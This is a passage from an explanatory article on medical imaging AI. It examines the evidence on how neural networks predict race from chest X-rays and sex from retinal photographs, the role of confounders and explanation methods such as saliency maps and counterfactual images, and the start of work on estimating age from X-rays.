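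Another test used CheXphoto, a version of CheXpert made from photographs of the X-rays. Race prediction was worse than on the original digital files but better than chance, which could mean an AUC of 0.55 or 0.90. Photographing an X-ray adds glare, blur and the camera's own processing, which should destroy any signal in the exact pixel values, such as the rounding pattern of one hospital's software. But the photograph still shows the patient's position, the direction of the beam and much of the original contrast. The test therefore rules out only the most fragile traces as the sole source of the signal.

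### Reducing an X-ray to its grey levels

Burns and colleagues tested whether grey levels alone reveal race, using 298,827 frontal chest X-rays from Indiana University, Emory, the University of Minnesota and MIMIC-CXR. For each image, they counted the pixels at each grey level from 0 (black) to 255 (white). They dropped the count for 0, because black pixels often come from later processing such as rotation, and turned the remaining counts into percentages.

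This reduced each X-ray to a list of 255 numbers, which record only how much of the image has each level of brightness. Shuffling the pixels at random would leave the list unchanged, so it contains no information about the shape or position of the ribs, heart or lungs.

On average, Black patients' images had more pixels at grey levels 10 to 65, a range that seems to cover background, skin, muscle and some lung. They had fewer at 170 to 190, where bone and some organs tend to fall. If denser bone were the main cue, Black patients' images would probably have more bright pixels. This is only weak evidence against bone as the main cue, because an X-ray overlays everything in the beam's path and each grey level can come from several tissues.

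The team then trained models to predict race from the lists. The abstract reports an AUC of 0.69 for the best neural network and 0.77 for gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Both figures come from all the collections pooled together and need qualifying.

The trees' AUC of 0.77 for telling Black patients from everyone else may be a mistake. The article lists it beside an accuracy of 68.5%, while the neural network's figures on the same task are almost exactly the reverse, an accuracy of 77.0% and an AUC of 0.684. About a quarter of the images come from Black patients, so a model that always answered "not Black" would be right about 75% of the time, and it would be odd for the best model to do so much worse. If the two numbers were swapped, the trees' AUC was about 0.69, about the same as the neural network's.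 But the article gives 0.77 in both its text and its table, so a swap is not certain.

Pooling the collections causes a separate problem, which shows in the AUCs for telling Black from White patients:

| Images | Neural network | Best tree model |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| The other three centres | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| All pooled | 0.69 | 0.70 |

The pooled AUC is higher than the AUC for either part, as one would expect if the models had learned to tell the collections apart. Counting only images of Black and White patients, Black patients make up about 19% of the images in MIMIC-CXR and about 45% at the other centres. A model that recognised only whether an image came from MIMIC-CXR would therefore reach an AUC of about 0.64. It could easily do so from the grey levels, because the team converted the other centres' files itself, while MIMIC-CXR is a public collection with its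 own image format.

Burns and colleagues observe that performance generally rises with dataset size, which might also explain the pooled result. But MIMIC-CXR, by far the largest single collection, gave some of the lowest AUCs. Minnesota, with fewer than 7,000 images of Black and White patients, gave the highest AUC for distinguishing the two groups, 0.74.

The Black patients in Minnesota averaged 47 years old and the White patients 61. If ages in each group follow a bell curve with the spread the team reports, age alone would separate the groups with an AUC of 0.70. It is unclear how much the models could use this age difference, because the team could not predict age well from grey levels in Emory images. Within a single source, then, grey levels mostly give an AUC between 0.6 and 0.7, which is a real signal but much weaker than the one networks find in whole images.

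### Why grey levels reflect both the body and the machine

A pixel's brightness depends on how many X-rays reached that part of the detector. A layer of tissue *x* centimetres thick lets through a fraction e^(−μ*x*) of the beam, where μ measures how strongly the tissue absorbs. For soft tissue in a chest X-ray, μ is roughly 0.2 per centimetre, so an extra 2 cm cuts the signal to e^(−0.4), or about 67% of what it was.

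Turning down the output of the X-ray tube by a third has the same effect. Digital systems generally build the picture from the logarithm of the signal, so both changes shift the affected pixels by the same amount. Apart from scatter and noise, the grey levels of a larger patient can match those of a smaller patient who received less radiation.

Other factors change the counts in their own ways:

- A higher tube voltage reduces the contrast between bone and soft tissue, which bunches the grey levels together.
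- A wider beam takes in more of the empty background beside the patient and adds dark pixels, as does a slimmer patient.
- A deep breath expands the lungs and also adds dark pixels.

Burns and colleagues converted each image by dividing every pixel's value by that of the brightest pixel and multiplying by 255, so each converted value also depended on the brightest pixel. A lung pixel with a raw value of 1,000 becomes 64 if the brightest pixel in the image is 4,000, but 71 if the brightest is 3,600. A single bright object, such as a metal marker or a pacemaker, can therefore change the converted values across the whole image.

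The team suggests that its models may have detected something like obesity rather than something like skin tone. Its results count against BMI as the whole explanation, though BMI is only a crude measure of build. When the team trained separate neural networks on underweight, normal, overweight and obese patients at Emory, the AUC for telling Black from White patients was between 0.62 and 0.65 in each group, about the same as for all the Emory images together.

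If the overall spread of grey were an important cue to race, evening out the contrast should make race harder to predict. Sutariya and Petersen tested this by applying CLAHE, which adjusts contrast tile by tile, before training networks to detect disease. A probe then predicted race from the networks' features with an AUC of 0.642, compared with 0.639 without CLAHE. On outside images from CheXpert, the AUCs were 0.624 with CLAHE and 0.623 without. CLAHE apparently made no difference, but this is only modest evidence against contrast as a cue, because the networks' features contained little information about race even without CLAHE. The researchers also tested only one strength of CLAHE and recommend testing others.

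### Holding the machine settings fixed

At Emory, Burns and colleagues could control the equipment more tightly. They had 72,188 images from one model of machine, the Carestream DRX-Revolution, a mobile unit that staff can wheel to the bedside. They restricted these images by tube voltage, by exposure, or by both. Exposure here means the amount of radiation, measured in milliampere-seconds (mAs). They then trained neural networks to tell Black from White patients, some on the grey-level counts and others on the whole images:

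| Images used, all from one model of machine | AUC from grey levels | AUC from whole images |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| One tube voltage | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| Exposure of 1 to 4 mAs | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| One voltage and exposure of 1 to 4 mAs | 0.62 | 0.99 |

The whole-image results are much better evidence against the equipment explanation than transfer between hospitals is. Networks trained on images that shared both machine model and tube voltage still predicted race almost perfectly from chest X-rays, so differences in either are not necessary for the prediction.

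The study controlled only weakly for exposure. More than 97% of the images already had an exposure between 1 and 4 mAs, so restricting the analysis to that range removed very few images and still let exposure vary fourfold. The restriction on voltage was stricter and kept about 37% of the images. The article gives the voltage as 125 kV in its methods and 120 kV in its tables, but this discrepancy does not affect the argument as long as the voltage was constant.

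The grey-level results are too erratic to interpret row by row. Fixing the voltage raised the AUC from 0.65 to 0.74. Restricting exposure as well removed only about 2% of the remaining images, but the AUC fell to 0.62. The same step lowered the AUC for telling Black patients from everyone else from 0.75 to 0.40, which is worse than guessing. Removing so few images should not have such a large effect, and the team trained each network only once. The differences probably reflect unstable training, and the gain from fixing the voltage may not be real.

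Combining more controls did not remove the grey-level signal. On the 5,718 images from male inpatients aged 60 to 80 that were taken at one voltage and in the same exposure range, the neural network's AUC was 0.69 and the best tree model's was 0.64.

Images taken on one machine at one voltage can still differ in several ways, including the distance from the tube to the patient, the angle of the beam, the patient's posture, the size of the field and the software's contrast settings. The whole-image networks could have used any of these differences. It is plausible that these differences contribute something, but much less plausible that they alone explain an AUC of 0.99, because they would have to identify a patient's race almost perfectly.

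### Beam direction and separate thresholds

How an X-ray is taken can influence a network's predictions of race even if the network does not need this information to make them. Lotter (2024) argued for such an influence in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (*Nature Communications*). Sutariya and Petersen cite this paper for the finding that technical parameters such as the view contribute heavily to a model's ability to detect race, and they therefore left side views out of their training data.

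An AUC of 0.99 on images from a single model of machine is hard to reconcile with "major contributors" if the phrase means that networks would do much worse without differences in how images were taken. The two findings are compatible if it means that changing the view changes the prediction. Suppose a network gives Black patients an average race score of 0.9 and White patients 0.1, and scores every back-to-front image 0.05 higher than a front-to-back image of the same patient. The view affects every prediction, but the network would still separate the groups almost perfectly if all the images had the same view.

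Lotter also studied how the view affects diagnosis. Earlier work had found that models missed disease more often in some groups, including Black patients, a gap known as underdiagnosis bias. According to *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotter reduced an underdiagnosis gap between racial groups by choosing a separate decision threshold for each view. The method does not require knowing the patient's race.

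An invented example shows how using a separate threshold for each view can remove a racial gap in missed disease. Suppose a model gives lower disease scores to images taken from back to front. With a single threshold, it misses 30% of sick patients imaged that way and 15% of those imaged from front to back. If 31% of sick Black patients and 24% of sick White patients are imaged from back to front, the model misses 19.7% of all sick Black patients and 18.6% of all sick White patients. Lowering the threshold for back-to-front images until the model misses 15% in both views removes the gap.

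The gap in this example is only about one percentage point, because it equals the difference in the mix of views (7 points) multiplied by the difference in the miss rate (15 points). The gap would be larger if either difference were larger. This may be the case in collections that include side views, since staff usually take them of patients who are well enough to stand, and rarely at the bedside.

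Setting a separate threshold for each view cannot remove a gap between patients who have the same view. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* compared racial groups across 117 chest X-ray models, each with a single threshold for all patients. Among patients from the same hospital, the false positive rate differed significantly between groups in 114 models. Among patients with the same hospital and the same view, it still did in 102.

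These figures concern healthy patients wrongly flagged, not sick patients missed, so they do not contradict Lotter. Differences in sensitivity, which correspond more closely to missed disease, were significant in at most 6 models. But the view can explain only part of the difference in false positives between racial groups.

### The equivalent factors in retinal photographs

In a retinal photograph, the corresponding factors are the camera, the part of the retina in view, the size of the pupil and the colour balance. A factor can produce a false signal only if it is linked to the label, so each matters more for some predictions than others.

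The make of camera is unlikely to explain how AI models predict sex. Men and women mostly attend the same clinics, so the camera used is a poor clue to a patient's sex. Poplin's team also predicted sex just as well in UK Biobank, which used a single model of camera, as in EyePACS.

Ethnicity is different, because clinics in different neighbourhoods often serve different ethnic groups. In EyePACS, the network could therefore have predicted ethnicity partly from the camera. Colour balance might be one cue, since a camera's software multiplies each pixel's red, green and blue values by factors the manufacturer chooses, and a redder picture may reflect either those factors or the pigment in the eye.

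This ambiguity is smaller in the study of premature infants by Coyner's team, because all the centres used one type of camera.

The pupil is the main concern for age estimates, because it narrows as people get older, which darkens the picture. Staff may also be more likely to use dilating drops when a pupil is too small to photograph through, which would make dilation itself a clue to age. Comparing the network's age estimates for the same eyes before and after the drops would measure the effect directly. If the estimate changed by several years within half an hour, the network would be relying partly on the pupil.

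The lens of the eye makes it harder to separate the effects of acquisition from biology. The lens yellows with age, which is a real biological change, but one outside the retina. The network detects it only because the camera photographs the retina through the lens. Cataract surgery replaces the clouded lens with a clear artificial one, so comparing photographs from before and after the operation would separate the ageing of the lens from that of the retina. Comparing pictures of the same eye centred on the disc and on the macula would similarly test the effect of the field of view.

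### Experiments that would separate the machine from the body

The most direct test for chest X-rays would be to image the same patients on two machines on the same day. A patient's race and anatomy would be the same in both images, so any change in the network's race score must come from the machine, the settings or the way the patient is standing. If the scores hardly changed, the signal would come from the patient. If they changed by as much as the average difference between racial groups, acquisition could account for most of that difference.

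Hospitals could get part of the answer without taking extra X-rays. A department with two rooms could assign patients to them at random, which would break any link between race and machine. A network trained on those images could still recognise the machine, but that would not help it predict race. Random assignment would not break the link between race and exposure settings, because exposure depends on the patient's size.

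Researchers could run a rougher version of the same-patient test on existing collections by comparing a network's race scores for the same patient's portable and standard X-rays. The MIMIC-CXR data that Burns and colleagues used has about four frontal images for each Black patient, and some patients must have had both types of X-ray. But patients usually get a portable X-ray when they are sicker, so differences in illness could also affect the score.

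Hospital systems usually store images after the manufacturer's software has adjusted the contrast, rather than the detector's original readings. Training networks on the original readings would test whether the software contributes to the signal they use to predict race. If these networks predicted race equally well, contrast processing could not be the source. Exposure, beam direction and posture would remain possible sources, since they affect the readings themselves. Gichoya and colleagues left work on images before reconstruction to future studies.

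Burns and colleagues suggest a prospective study that would use the same type of machine, configuration and protocol for every scan and control for BMI and disease. Their own study was retrospective, so they could only select from existing images. A completely fixed protocol would also have a clinical drawback, because an exposure that suits a slim patient gives a poor image of a large one.

Research programmes such as UK Biobank come closer to this design than hospitals do, because they scan volunteers to a standard protocol instead of adapting the scan to an illness. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* trained networks on UK Biobank heart MRI scans to tell Black from White participants. The networks succeeded despite the standard protocol, but their accuracy fell almost to chance when the researchers cropped the images tightly around the heart, which removed the fat under the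 skin and many of the image artefacts. The fat is part of the participant's body, but artefacts can depend on both the body and the scanner.

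## Visual explanations and the hypotheses they suggest

Researchers can filter images, match patients or fix the machine settings to test an explanation they already have. They can also start from a trained network and look for whatever changes its prediction. A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most influenced the network. A counterfactual image is a generated version of an image, altered to change the network's prediction. More recently, researchers have used language models to compare two large sets of images and list the differences in words. All of these methods produce hypotheses that still have to be tested.

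### How a saliency map is computed

Banerjee and colleagues used a common method called Grad-CAM. The last layers of an image network produce a stack of small grids, and each grid records where in the image one learned pattern appears. In the type of network they used for most of these tests, an image of 224 by 224 pixels ends up as 1,024 grids of 7 by 7 cells, so each cell corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels. The software makes the map in four steps:

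1. It takes one output, such as the score for "Black", and calculates how much that score would change if the number in each cell of each grid rose slightly.
2. It averages those changes over each grid, which gives the grid a single weight.
3. It multiplies every grid by its weight, adds the results cell by cell and sets negative totals to zero.
4. It stretches the resulting 7-by-7 grid to the size of the image and colours it, usually from blue for low values to red for high ones.

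Suppose there are only two grids of three cells each. The first contains 4, 1 and 0 and has a weight of 0.5. The second contains 0, 2 and 3 and has a weight of −0.2. The weighted totals for the three cells are 2.0, 0.1 and −0.6, so the map marks the first cell strongly and the third not at all.

Each grid responds to a particular pattern, but adding the grids in the third step keeps only the position, so the map doesn't show which pattern led to the prediction. A red patch over the collarbone could come from the bone's density, its height in the picture, a tube that crosses it or the graininess of the image there, and the map would look the same in every case. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* describes this as the difference between the "where" and the "what".

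Software also usually rescales each map to the same highest value, so every map has a red area even when the evidence is thinly spread. Because the first step concerns slight changes, a red patch does not mean that the network would fail without that region. Researchers have to cover the region and test the network again to find out.

### Maps and masks for race

Banerjee and colleagues made saliency maps for randomly chosen chest X-rays, CT slices, hand and neck X-rays and mammograms, including some that the networks had misclassified. Five radiologists assessed the maps by eye. The team saw no consistent location, and no anatomical structure stood out. Sorting the mammogram maps by race and breast density revealed no pattern either. In the journal version, Gichoya and colleagues call the saliency experiments "non-contributory".

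This was a visual judgement about a sample of maps. Aligning the chests and averaging thousands of maps for each group might have revealed a tendency too weak to see in single images. But the patch experiments give reason to expect this result. If almost any part of the upper chest can reveal race, the reddest cell may differ from one patient to the next for trivial reasons.

The team then tested whether the networks needed the marked regions. For each chest X-ray from MIMIC-CXR, they selected the pixels that the map marked, drew the smallest rectangle containing all of them, blanked it out and gave the image to a network trained on intact X-rays. The published results disagree:

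| Where the figure appears | AUC after masking |
|---|---|
| Journal article, main text | At least 0.67 |
| Preprint, main text | Above 0.86 |
| Preprint, supplementary table | 0.88 for Asian patients, 0.79 for Black, 0.79 for White |

On intact images, the same network scored 0.93 or 0.94 for each group. The preprint's text describes the decrease as slight, but its table does not support this. For Black and White patients, the share of pairs that the network ranked wrongly rose from 6% to 21%. Blanking out both lungs had lowered the network's score less.

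By any of these figures, the network could still predict race better than chance without the marked regions. It is harder to tell how much it had relied on them. The rectangle had to contain every marked pixel, so two small red areas in opposite corners would blank out most of the image. The network had also never seen a blank rectangle in training. The preprint does not test a rectangle of the same size at a random position, which would have measured how much of the drop in performance came from the blanking itself.

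The mask may also have covered the wrong pixels. The preprint defines the masked pixels as those with a blue value above 0.1, although blue usually marks the lowest scores. The mask covered the right area only if the software stored the colours in reverse order, as some image libraries do.

### How researchers make counterfactual images

Suppose a network scores a chest X-ray 0.30 for "Black". A generator then redraws the X-ray with slightly more visible ribs and no other change, and the score rises to 0.55. A saliency map might have marked the ribs, but the pair of images also shows that the network responds to how visible they are.

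Researchers use a generator trained on real X-rays to limit their search to realistic-looking changes that alter a network's score. If they altered pixels directly, the smallest change that moved the score would usually look like faint noise.

Researchers at Google did this in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, which reached a journal in 2024. They used a method called StylEx on eight prediction tasks, three with fundus photographs, three with photographs of the outside of the eye and two with chest X-rays. The work had four stages:

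1. They trained a classifier for each task. They wanted an AUC of roughly 0.8 or more, to be sure that there was a signal to explain, although four of the eight classifiers fell short and the lowest reached 0.70.
2. They trained a generator alongside each classifier. An encoder compresses an image into a list of numbers and the generator rebuilds the image from them. Training penalises the pair if the rebuilt image looks artificial, if it differs from the original, or if the classifier scores it differently. The last penalty pushes the generator to preserve whatever the classifier uses.
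3. They searched the generator's 5,952 internal settings for ones that move the classifier's score. They discarded the first 2,048, which tended to make coarse and unrealistic changes, and shifted each of the others up and down by four standard deviations on 1,000 images. They kept a setting if it changed the score by more than 0.15 in enough images, usually about 10% of each class, and in a consistent direction.
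4. They showed the surviving changes to a panel of experts as short animations.

The third stage affects what the method can find. If a setting follows a bell curve, only about one image in 30,000 lies four standard deviations above the average. The search therefore measures how a classifier responds to extremes, and a setting can pass even if it makes little difference for most patients. Discarding the coarse settings may also have removed overall build and posture, which are plausible cues to race.

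The researchers adjusted the cut-off by hand until about ten settings remained for each classifier. This keeps the list short enough for people to review, but it does not measure how much of the classifier's AUC the listed changes explain together.

### How the experts sorted the changes

The panel brought together machine learning engineers, social scientists and a clinical specialist for each type of image. The clinician described each change first. The social scientists then added their interpretations, everyone searched the literature separately, and the panel met to agree on a reading. These are some of the results:

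| Prediction | Change to the image | Effect on the score | The panel's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal chest X-ray | Larger left side of the heart | Rises | Known sign of heart disease |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | Darker image | Rises | Possibly confounded by portable X-rays of sicker patients |
| Smoker, from the retina | Wider veins | Rises | Known |
| High blood pressure, from the retina | Narrower small arteries | Rises | Known |
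| Low haemoglobin, from the outer eye | Thicker eyeliner | Rises | Confounded by sex |
| High blood sugar, from the outer eye | Paler eyelid margin | Rises | New, possibly a sign of gland disease |
| Male sex, from the retina | More visible vessels beneath the retina | Rises | New, and the opposite of what earlier work suggested |

The known signs act as a positive control. Nobody programmed the software with the fact that smoking widens the retinal veins, so finding this change is evidence that the method can uncover a real association. It is weaker evidence about the new signs, which no earlier measurements confirm.

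The researchers had trained the classifier to predict sex as well as haemoglobin, which gave them an automatic check on the eyeliner result. Adding eyeliner also raised the score for female sex. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, so the classifier was using a sign of sex rather than a direct sign of low haemoglobin. This check works only for confounders that are labelled in the data.

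Another change shows how easily an expert can explain a result after the fact. Corneal arcus, a pale ring around the edge of the cornea, is more common in older people, and blood sugar tends to rise with age. Before they knew the direction of the effect, the medical experts therefore expected a thicker ring to raise the score for high blood sugar, but it lowered the score. The team then proposed a new explanation that sounded as reasonable as the first. The data came from a screening programme that referred its sickest patients elsewhere, they suggested, so the older people who remained were unusually healthy. Comparing blood sugar and eye disease across ages in the same data supported this.

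For each type of image, one expert chose which changes the panel would discuss, partly by whether they were easy to see and looked physiologically plausible. This saved time but made new discoveries less likely, because a sign that clinicians have never noticed is likely to be faint or unfamiliar. The researchers also report changes that the experts could see in the animations but could not describe or explain.

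The paper's results section links abnormality to over-exposed, darker chest X-rays, but its abstract and discussion attribute the effect to under-exposure, which makes the image lighter. Portable imaging, the suspected confounder, could cause either.

### Three visible cues to race

Google's race classifier used 162,639 chest X-rays from 47,621 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess and separated Black patients from everyone else with an AUC of 0.96. The paper reports three alterations that changed the classifier's score.

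Making the ribs, shoulder blades, upper arm bones or spine more prominent raised the classifier's score for "Black". The panel noted that denser bone would look like this and that average bone density is higher in Black populations. But it declined to call the difference biological, since nutrition, environmental exposure and other unmeasured factors also affect bone. The paper's discussion goes further, stating that associations with race do not represent a biological phenomenon. The method cannot establish that either, because it shows which features a classifier responds to, not what caused them.

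The bone cue is consistent with the earlier finding that networks can still predict race after researchers flatten the brightest pixels, because a network can use bone when it is visible and other cues when it is not. The grey-level counts of Burns and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the bone cue, because Black patients' images had fewer pixels in the range where bone tends to fall.

Enlarging the upper lungs lowered the score for "Black". Large upper lungs are a sign of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which is often caused by smoking. The panel considered this a likely confounder. Some studies suggest that the disease is less common among Black people, while others report that Black patients get less screening for it.

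Raising the collarbones relative to the tops of the lungs also lowered the score. The panel first suggested that high collarbones indicate a portable X-ray taken lying down. White patients in this collection had a larger share of front-to-back images than Black patients, which fits the direction of the cue, although the panel had expected Black patients to have more portable X-rays because they are in hospital more often. The panel's second idea was that low bone density curves the spine and lowers the collarbones, but this would have the opposite effect on the score.

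The difference in views is small, so it could explain the network's response to collarbones without accounting for much of its accuracy. To check, the researchers could train a second classifier on only back-to-front images and see whether raising the collarbones still lowers the score.

### Describing the differences in words

*RadDiff* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that compares two sets of chest X-rays and lists the differences in ordinary language. The system takes 20 images from each set, and one model writes a caption for each in the style of a radiology report. A language model then uses the captions and images to propose findings that are more common in the first set. Another model, trained on X-rays paired with reports, scores how closely every image in the full sets matches each proposed finding.

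Each phrase's score is its average match with the first set of images minus its average match with the second. If "enlarged heart" averages 0.30 on the first set and 0.24 on the second, it scores 0.06. The highest-scoring phrases go back to the language model for another round, along with enlarged crops of the regions they refer to.

The team tested the system on 57 pairs of image sets from MIMIC-CXR, each with a difference that radiologists had validated, such as fluid around the lung in only one set. Its top answer scored 47%, with half credit for partial matches, compared with 2% for the general-purpose system it builds on. On the hardest pairs it scored 23%. The top answer was therefore often wrong even when the true difference was one a radiologist could name.

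For race, Shen and colleagues trained a classifier on 15,000 X-rays, with 5,000 each from White, Asian and Black patients. It reached about 75% accuracy, where guessing would give 33%. They kept the X-rays that it labelled White or Asian with more than 95% confidence and had the system compare the two sets in both directions. Among the highest-ranked differences were:

| More common in the White set | More common in the Asian set |
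|---|---|
| Implanted drug ports ending near the heart | Well-expanded lungs |
| Breathing tubes ending 3.5 cm above the fork of the windpipe | No consolidation or collapsed lung |
| Large hiatal hernia, where part of the stomach sits in the chest | Small collapse at the top of the right lung |
| Over-inflated lungs with flattened diaphragms | Large mass in the upper right lung |
| Small amounts of fluid around both lungs | Mostly normal findings |

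Shen and colleagues conclude that non-biological confounders largely drive the prediction of race from medical images, and they describe the cues as related to how the images were taken, not to anatomy. Their experiment supports neither claim well.

Most of the cues come from the patient, not from how the image was acquired. A hiatal hernia is anatomical, fluid around the lungs is also inside the body, and a drug port reflects the patient's illness and treatment. None of the listed cues involves the exposure, the beam direction or the machine.

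The system is also limited to the vocabulary of radiology reports, because its captioning and scoring models learned from them. Reports mention tubes, fluid and masses but rarely the width of a rib or the thickness of the shoulder muscles. The system would therefore tend to return devices and diseases even if the classifier relied entirely on the skeleton, so the absence of anatomy from the list is only weak evidence that the classifier doesn't use it.

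The comparison also does not establish what the classifier used. It describes how two sets of images differ, and the classifier may ignore any particular difference. Shen and colleagues did not retest the classifier with the tubes hidden. They matched their pneumonia patients for age and sex but did not do so in the race comparison. If the White patients were older, age could explain the over-inflated lungs and several other differences on the list.

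The disease-label experiments by Gichoya's team are more direct evidence against the claim. The labels, which cover fluid and support devices, predicted whether a patient in MIMIC-CXR was Asian with an AUC of at most 0.57, but networks identified Asian patients well from X-rays with no finding. Visible disease therefore cannot be the main source of the signal, although an X-ray with no finding may still show a tube.

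Some of the listed differences also contradict each other. For Asian patients, the full set includes both more small lung collapses and more images without one, both low and high lung volumes, and both more normal findings and more complications such as pneumonia. The researchers did not report how large any of the differences were in terms of patients, so a reader cannot tell which ones matter.

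Shen and colleagues also interpret the normal findings as a sign of underdiagnosis, because these accounted for seven of the top ten differences for Asian patients and none for White patients. But their classifier predicted race and made no diagnoses, and the Asian patients it was most confident about may simply have been healthier. To detect underdiagnosis, they would need a model that diagnoses disease and a reliable record of who was ill.

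One cue that does recur is over-inflated lungs. They appear on the system's lists for White patients in comparison with both Asian and Black patients, and enlarging the upper lungs with the Google generator lowered the score for "Black". The two methods are quite different, but both may have used data from the same Boston hospital, so their agreement could reflect who was treated there. Images from another city, with smoking records, would be a good way to test whether the cue holds up.

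### Sex in the retina, from prediction to hypothesis

Researchers have proposed more specific features for sex in retinal images than for race in chest images. After models predicted sex from retinal images with AUCs as high as 0.97, researchers asked how men's and women's retinas differ.

One approach is to measure features that people can define. Yamashita and colleagues (2020) did this for young adults, and their model, which used disc shape, colour and similar measurements, reached an AUC of about 0.78, compared with 0.97 for deep learning. If the scores follow bell curves, these AUCs correspond to gaps between the sexes of 1.09 and 2.66 standard deviations. The squares of the gaps, 1.2 and 7.1, can be compared as amounts of signal because squared gaps add up when cues are independent. By this measure, the named features recover about a sixth of the deep learning signal, and about a quarter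 of the signal in the Google classifier, which scored 0.94 for sex.

These fractions are rough because the measurements and the networks come from different people and cameras, but they show why an AUC of 0.78 should not be read as most of the way to 0.97. The named features are real clues, but most of what the networks detect has not been identified.

A second hypothesis is that men and women differ at the fovea and that disease there hides the difference. At Moorfields, Korot's classifier was less accurate on eyes with foveal disease. If such eyes made up 40% of the photographs, the published accuracies imply that it was right for only about 68% of them.

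Disease could also have lowered the accuracy because swelling and bleeding alter the colour of a wide area, and because people with eye disease are often older and harder to photograph well. Covering the fovea in images of healthy eyes and retraining the network would test the fovea's role more directly, if researchers compared the result with covering an equal area elsewhere. In the clinical patients of Munk and colleagues, scans of the retina's layers gave a higher AUC for sex than photographs did. This is consistent with a difference in the shape or thickness of the retina that a flat picture shows poorly, but it does not show that the difference is at the fovea.

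A third hypothesis came from the counterfactual images. The Google classifier for sex used photographs of 62,631 UK Biobank volunteers. Its score for "male" rose when the generator made the vessels of the choroid, the layer beneath the retina, more visible. How clearly the choroid shows through depends on pigment and on how far a short-sighted eye has stretched.

The researchers expected the opposite, but the four earlier studies they cite measured how thick the choroid is, not how visible its vessels are in a photograph, so both results could be right. The panel suggested that men and women in UK Biobank might differ in short-sightedness or pigment, in which case the network had found a difference specific to this group of volunteers. The paper's discussion is more optimistic, and presents the related finding that a more pigmented retina raises the score for "female" as further evidence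 of sex differences in the choroid.

The colour measurements and the choroid cue could describe the same difference. A visible choroid makes a photograph redder, which lowers the relative share of green and blue, and Yamashita's team found more green and blue in women. Researchers could test this by adding a measure of choroid visibility to the colour model. If the AUC hardly rose, the two cues would largely overlap.

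Researchers could also test whether people can learn to see the signal with practice, which ophthalmologists have lacked. They could train one group with labelled examples and feedback, give another group the same pictures without labels, and test both on new photographs from a different camera. If the trained group did better, it would show that people can learn to see the signal, even if nobody could describe it.

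The test would need enough photographs to distinguish skill from guessing. With 100 photographs, half of them from men, someone who guesses will usually score between 40% and 60%, so one person's score of 60% is weak evidence of skill. With 400, the range narrows to between 45% and 55%. Researchers could then teach a third group only the named features, such as a more oval disc in women. Comparing that group's score with the score of people trained on whole pictures would show how much visible information the named features leave out.

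### From a model's cue to a biological finding

A cue found with a generator, a map or a language model shows what a network responds to or how two sets of images differ. Researchers need to take several more steps before treating it as a fact about bodies, as with the bone cue in chest X-rays.

The researchers should first measure bone density without the model. A bone density scan does this for each patient, using two X-ray energies to separate bone from soft tissue. If the classifier's score rises with measured density among Black patients and, separately, among White patients, the network is responding to density. If it does not, the visible ribs in the generated images may represent something else, such as thinner tissue around the bone. Measuring density from the generated images would be circular, because the researchers made those images to change the classifier's score.

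Tests of these hypotheses also need new patients. A search through thousands of settings will find some that matter only in the images at hand, and testing them on those same images would appear to confirm them. Even on new data, running several tests raises the chance of a false alarm. If ten features make no difference and researchers test each at the usual 5% level, the chance that at least one appears significant is about 40%. Stating in advance which features to test, and the expected direction of each effect, limits this risk. The wrong first guesses about the corneal ring and the collarbones show why the direction matters.

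The smaller the difference between two groups, the more people a study needs to detect it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, a study needs about 175 people in each group. A measurement that differs this little between the groups gives an AUC of only 0.58 by itself.

A study that searches for visual cues also has to control for how the images were taken. Tube voltage affects how strongly bone stands out, so two groups with identical skeletons can appear to differ if staff X-ray them at different voltages. Burns and colleagues found that models could still predict race when the voltage was held constant, but the bone cue might disappear. Testing this would require repeating the search for cues on X-rays taken at one voltage.

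A proposed mechanism should then predict something new. If differences in bone density come from diet or physical work, they should shrink between groups with similar histories. If they are inherited, they should follow genetic ancestry more closely than they follow self-reported race, even among people who have lived in similar conditions. Fitting the direction of the original cue is weak support for an explanation, since experts could often find a plausible story for either direction.

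A feature that passes all these tests may still explain only a small part of the model's performance. If bone density differed between Black and White patients by half a standard deviation, that would be a substantial biological or social difference, but it would give an AUC of only 0.64. On the scale used for the retina, it would account for about 3% of the signal behind an AUC of 0.98.

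## Follow-up studies: estimated age and the risk of death

To test whether a network responds to bone density, researchers have to measure bone density some other way. They can check age estimates in another way, by following patients over time. If a network estimates from a chest X-ray that a 60-year-old is 68, the estimate could be wrong, or the patient's chest could have aged faster than most. If faster ageing explains some of these errors, people whose estimated age is higher than their actual age should die sooner, on average, than others of the same actual age.

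A network's errors about race cannot be checked this way, because if it labels a White patient as Black, no later event in the patient's life would show whether the mistake contained information.

The age gap is a person's estimated age minus their actual age, so it is positive for people who look older than they are. Researchers often call the estimate a "biological age", meaning how worn a body is rather than how long it has lived. Doctors make a similar judgement by eye. *Deep learning-based age estimation from chest X-rays indicates cardiovascular prognosis* (Ieki, Ito and colleagues, 2022) cites studies in which people whose faces looked old for their age had more advanced artery disease, lower bone density and higher mortality.

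### Hazard ratios

The hazard is the death rate among people who are still alive. If 10 of every 1,000 people in one group die each year and 15 of every 1,000 in another, the hazard ratio is 1.5. A ratio given per year of age gap compounds, so 1.02 per year becomes 1.02¹⁰, or about 1.22, for a gap of ten years.

Researchers usually use a Cox model to estimate how the risk of death varies with the gap between estimated and actual age. This regression compares people who are alike in the other characteristics included in the model. Actual age has to be one of those characteristics because adult death rates roughly double every eight years, so even a small remaining age difference between two groups can look like an effect of the gap.

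### Models trained only to estimate age

Ieki and colleagues trained a network on about 102,000 X-rays from ChestX-ray14, the public American collection, to estimate age. The network's average error was 3.67 years on held-out images and 4.95 years on images of 245 Japanese patients. Four physicians and three radiologists also estimated ages from the Japanese images, and the average of their seven estimates was off by about ten years.

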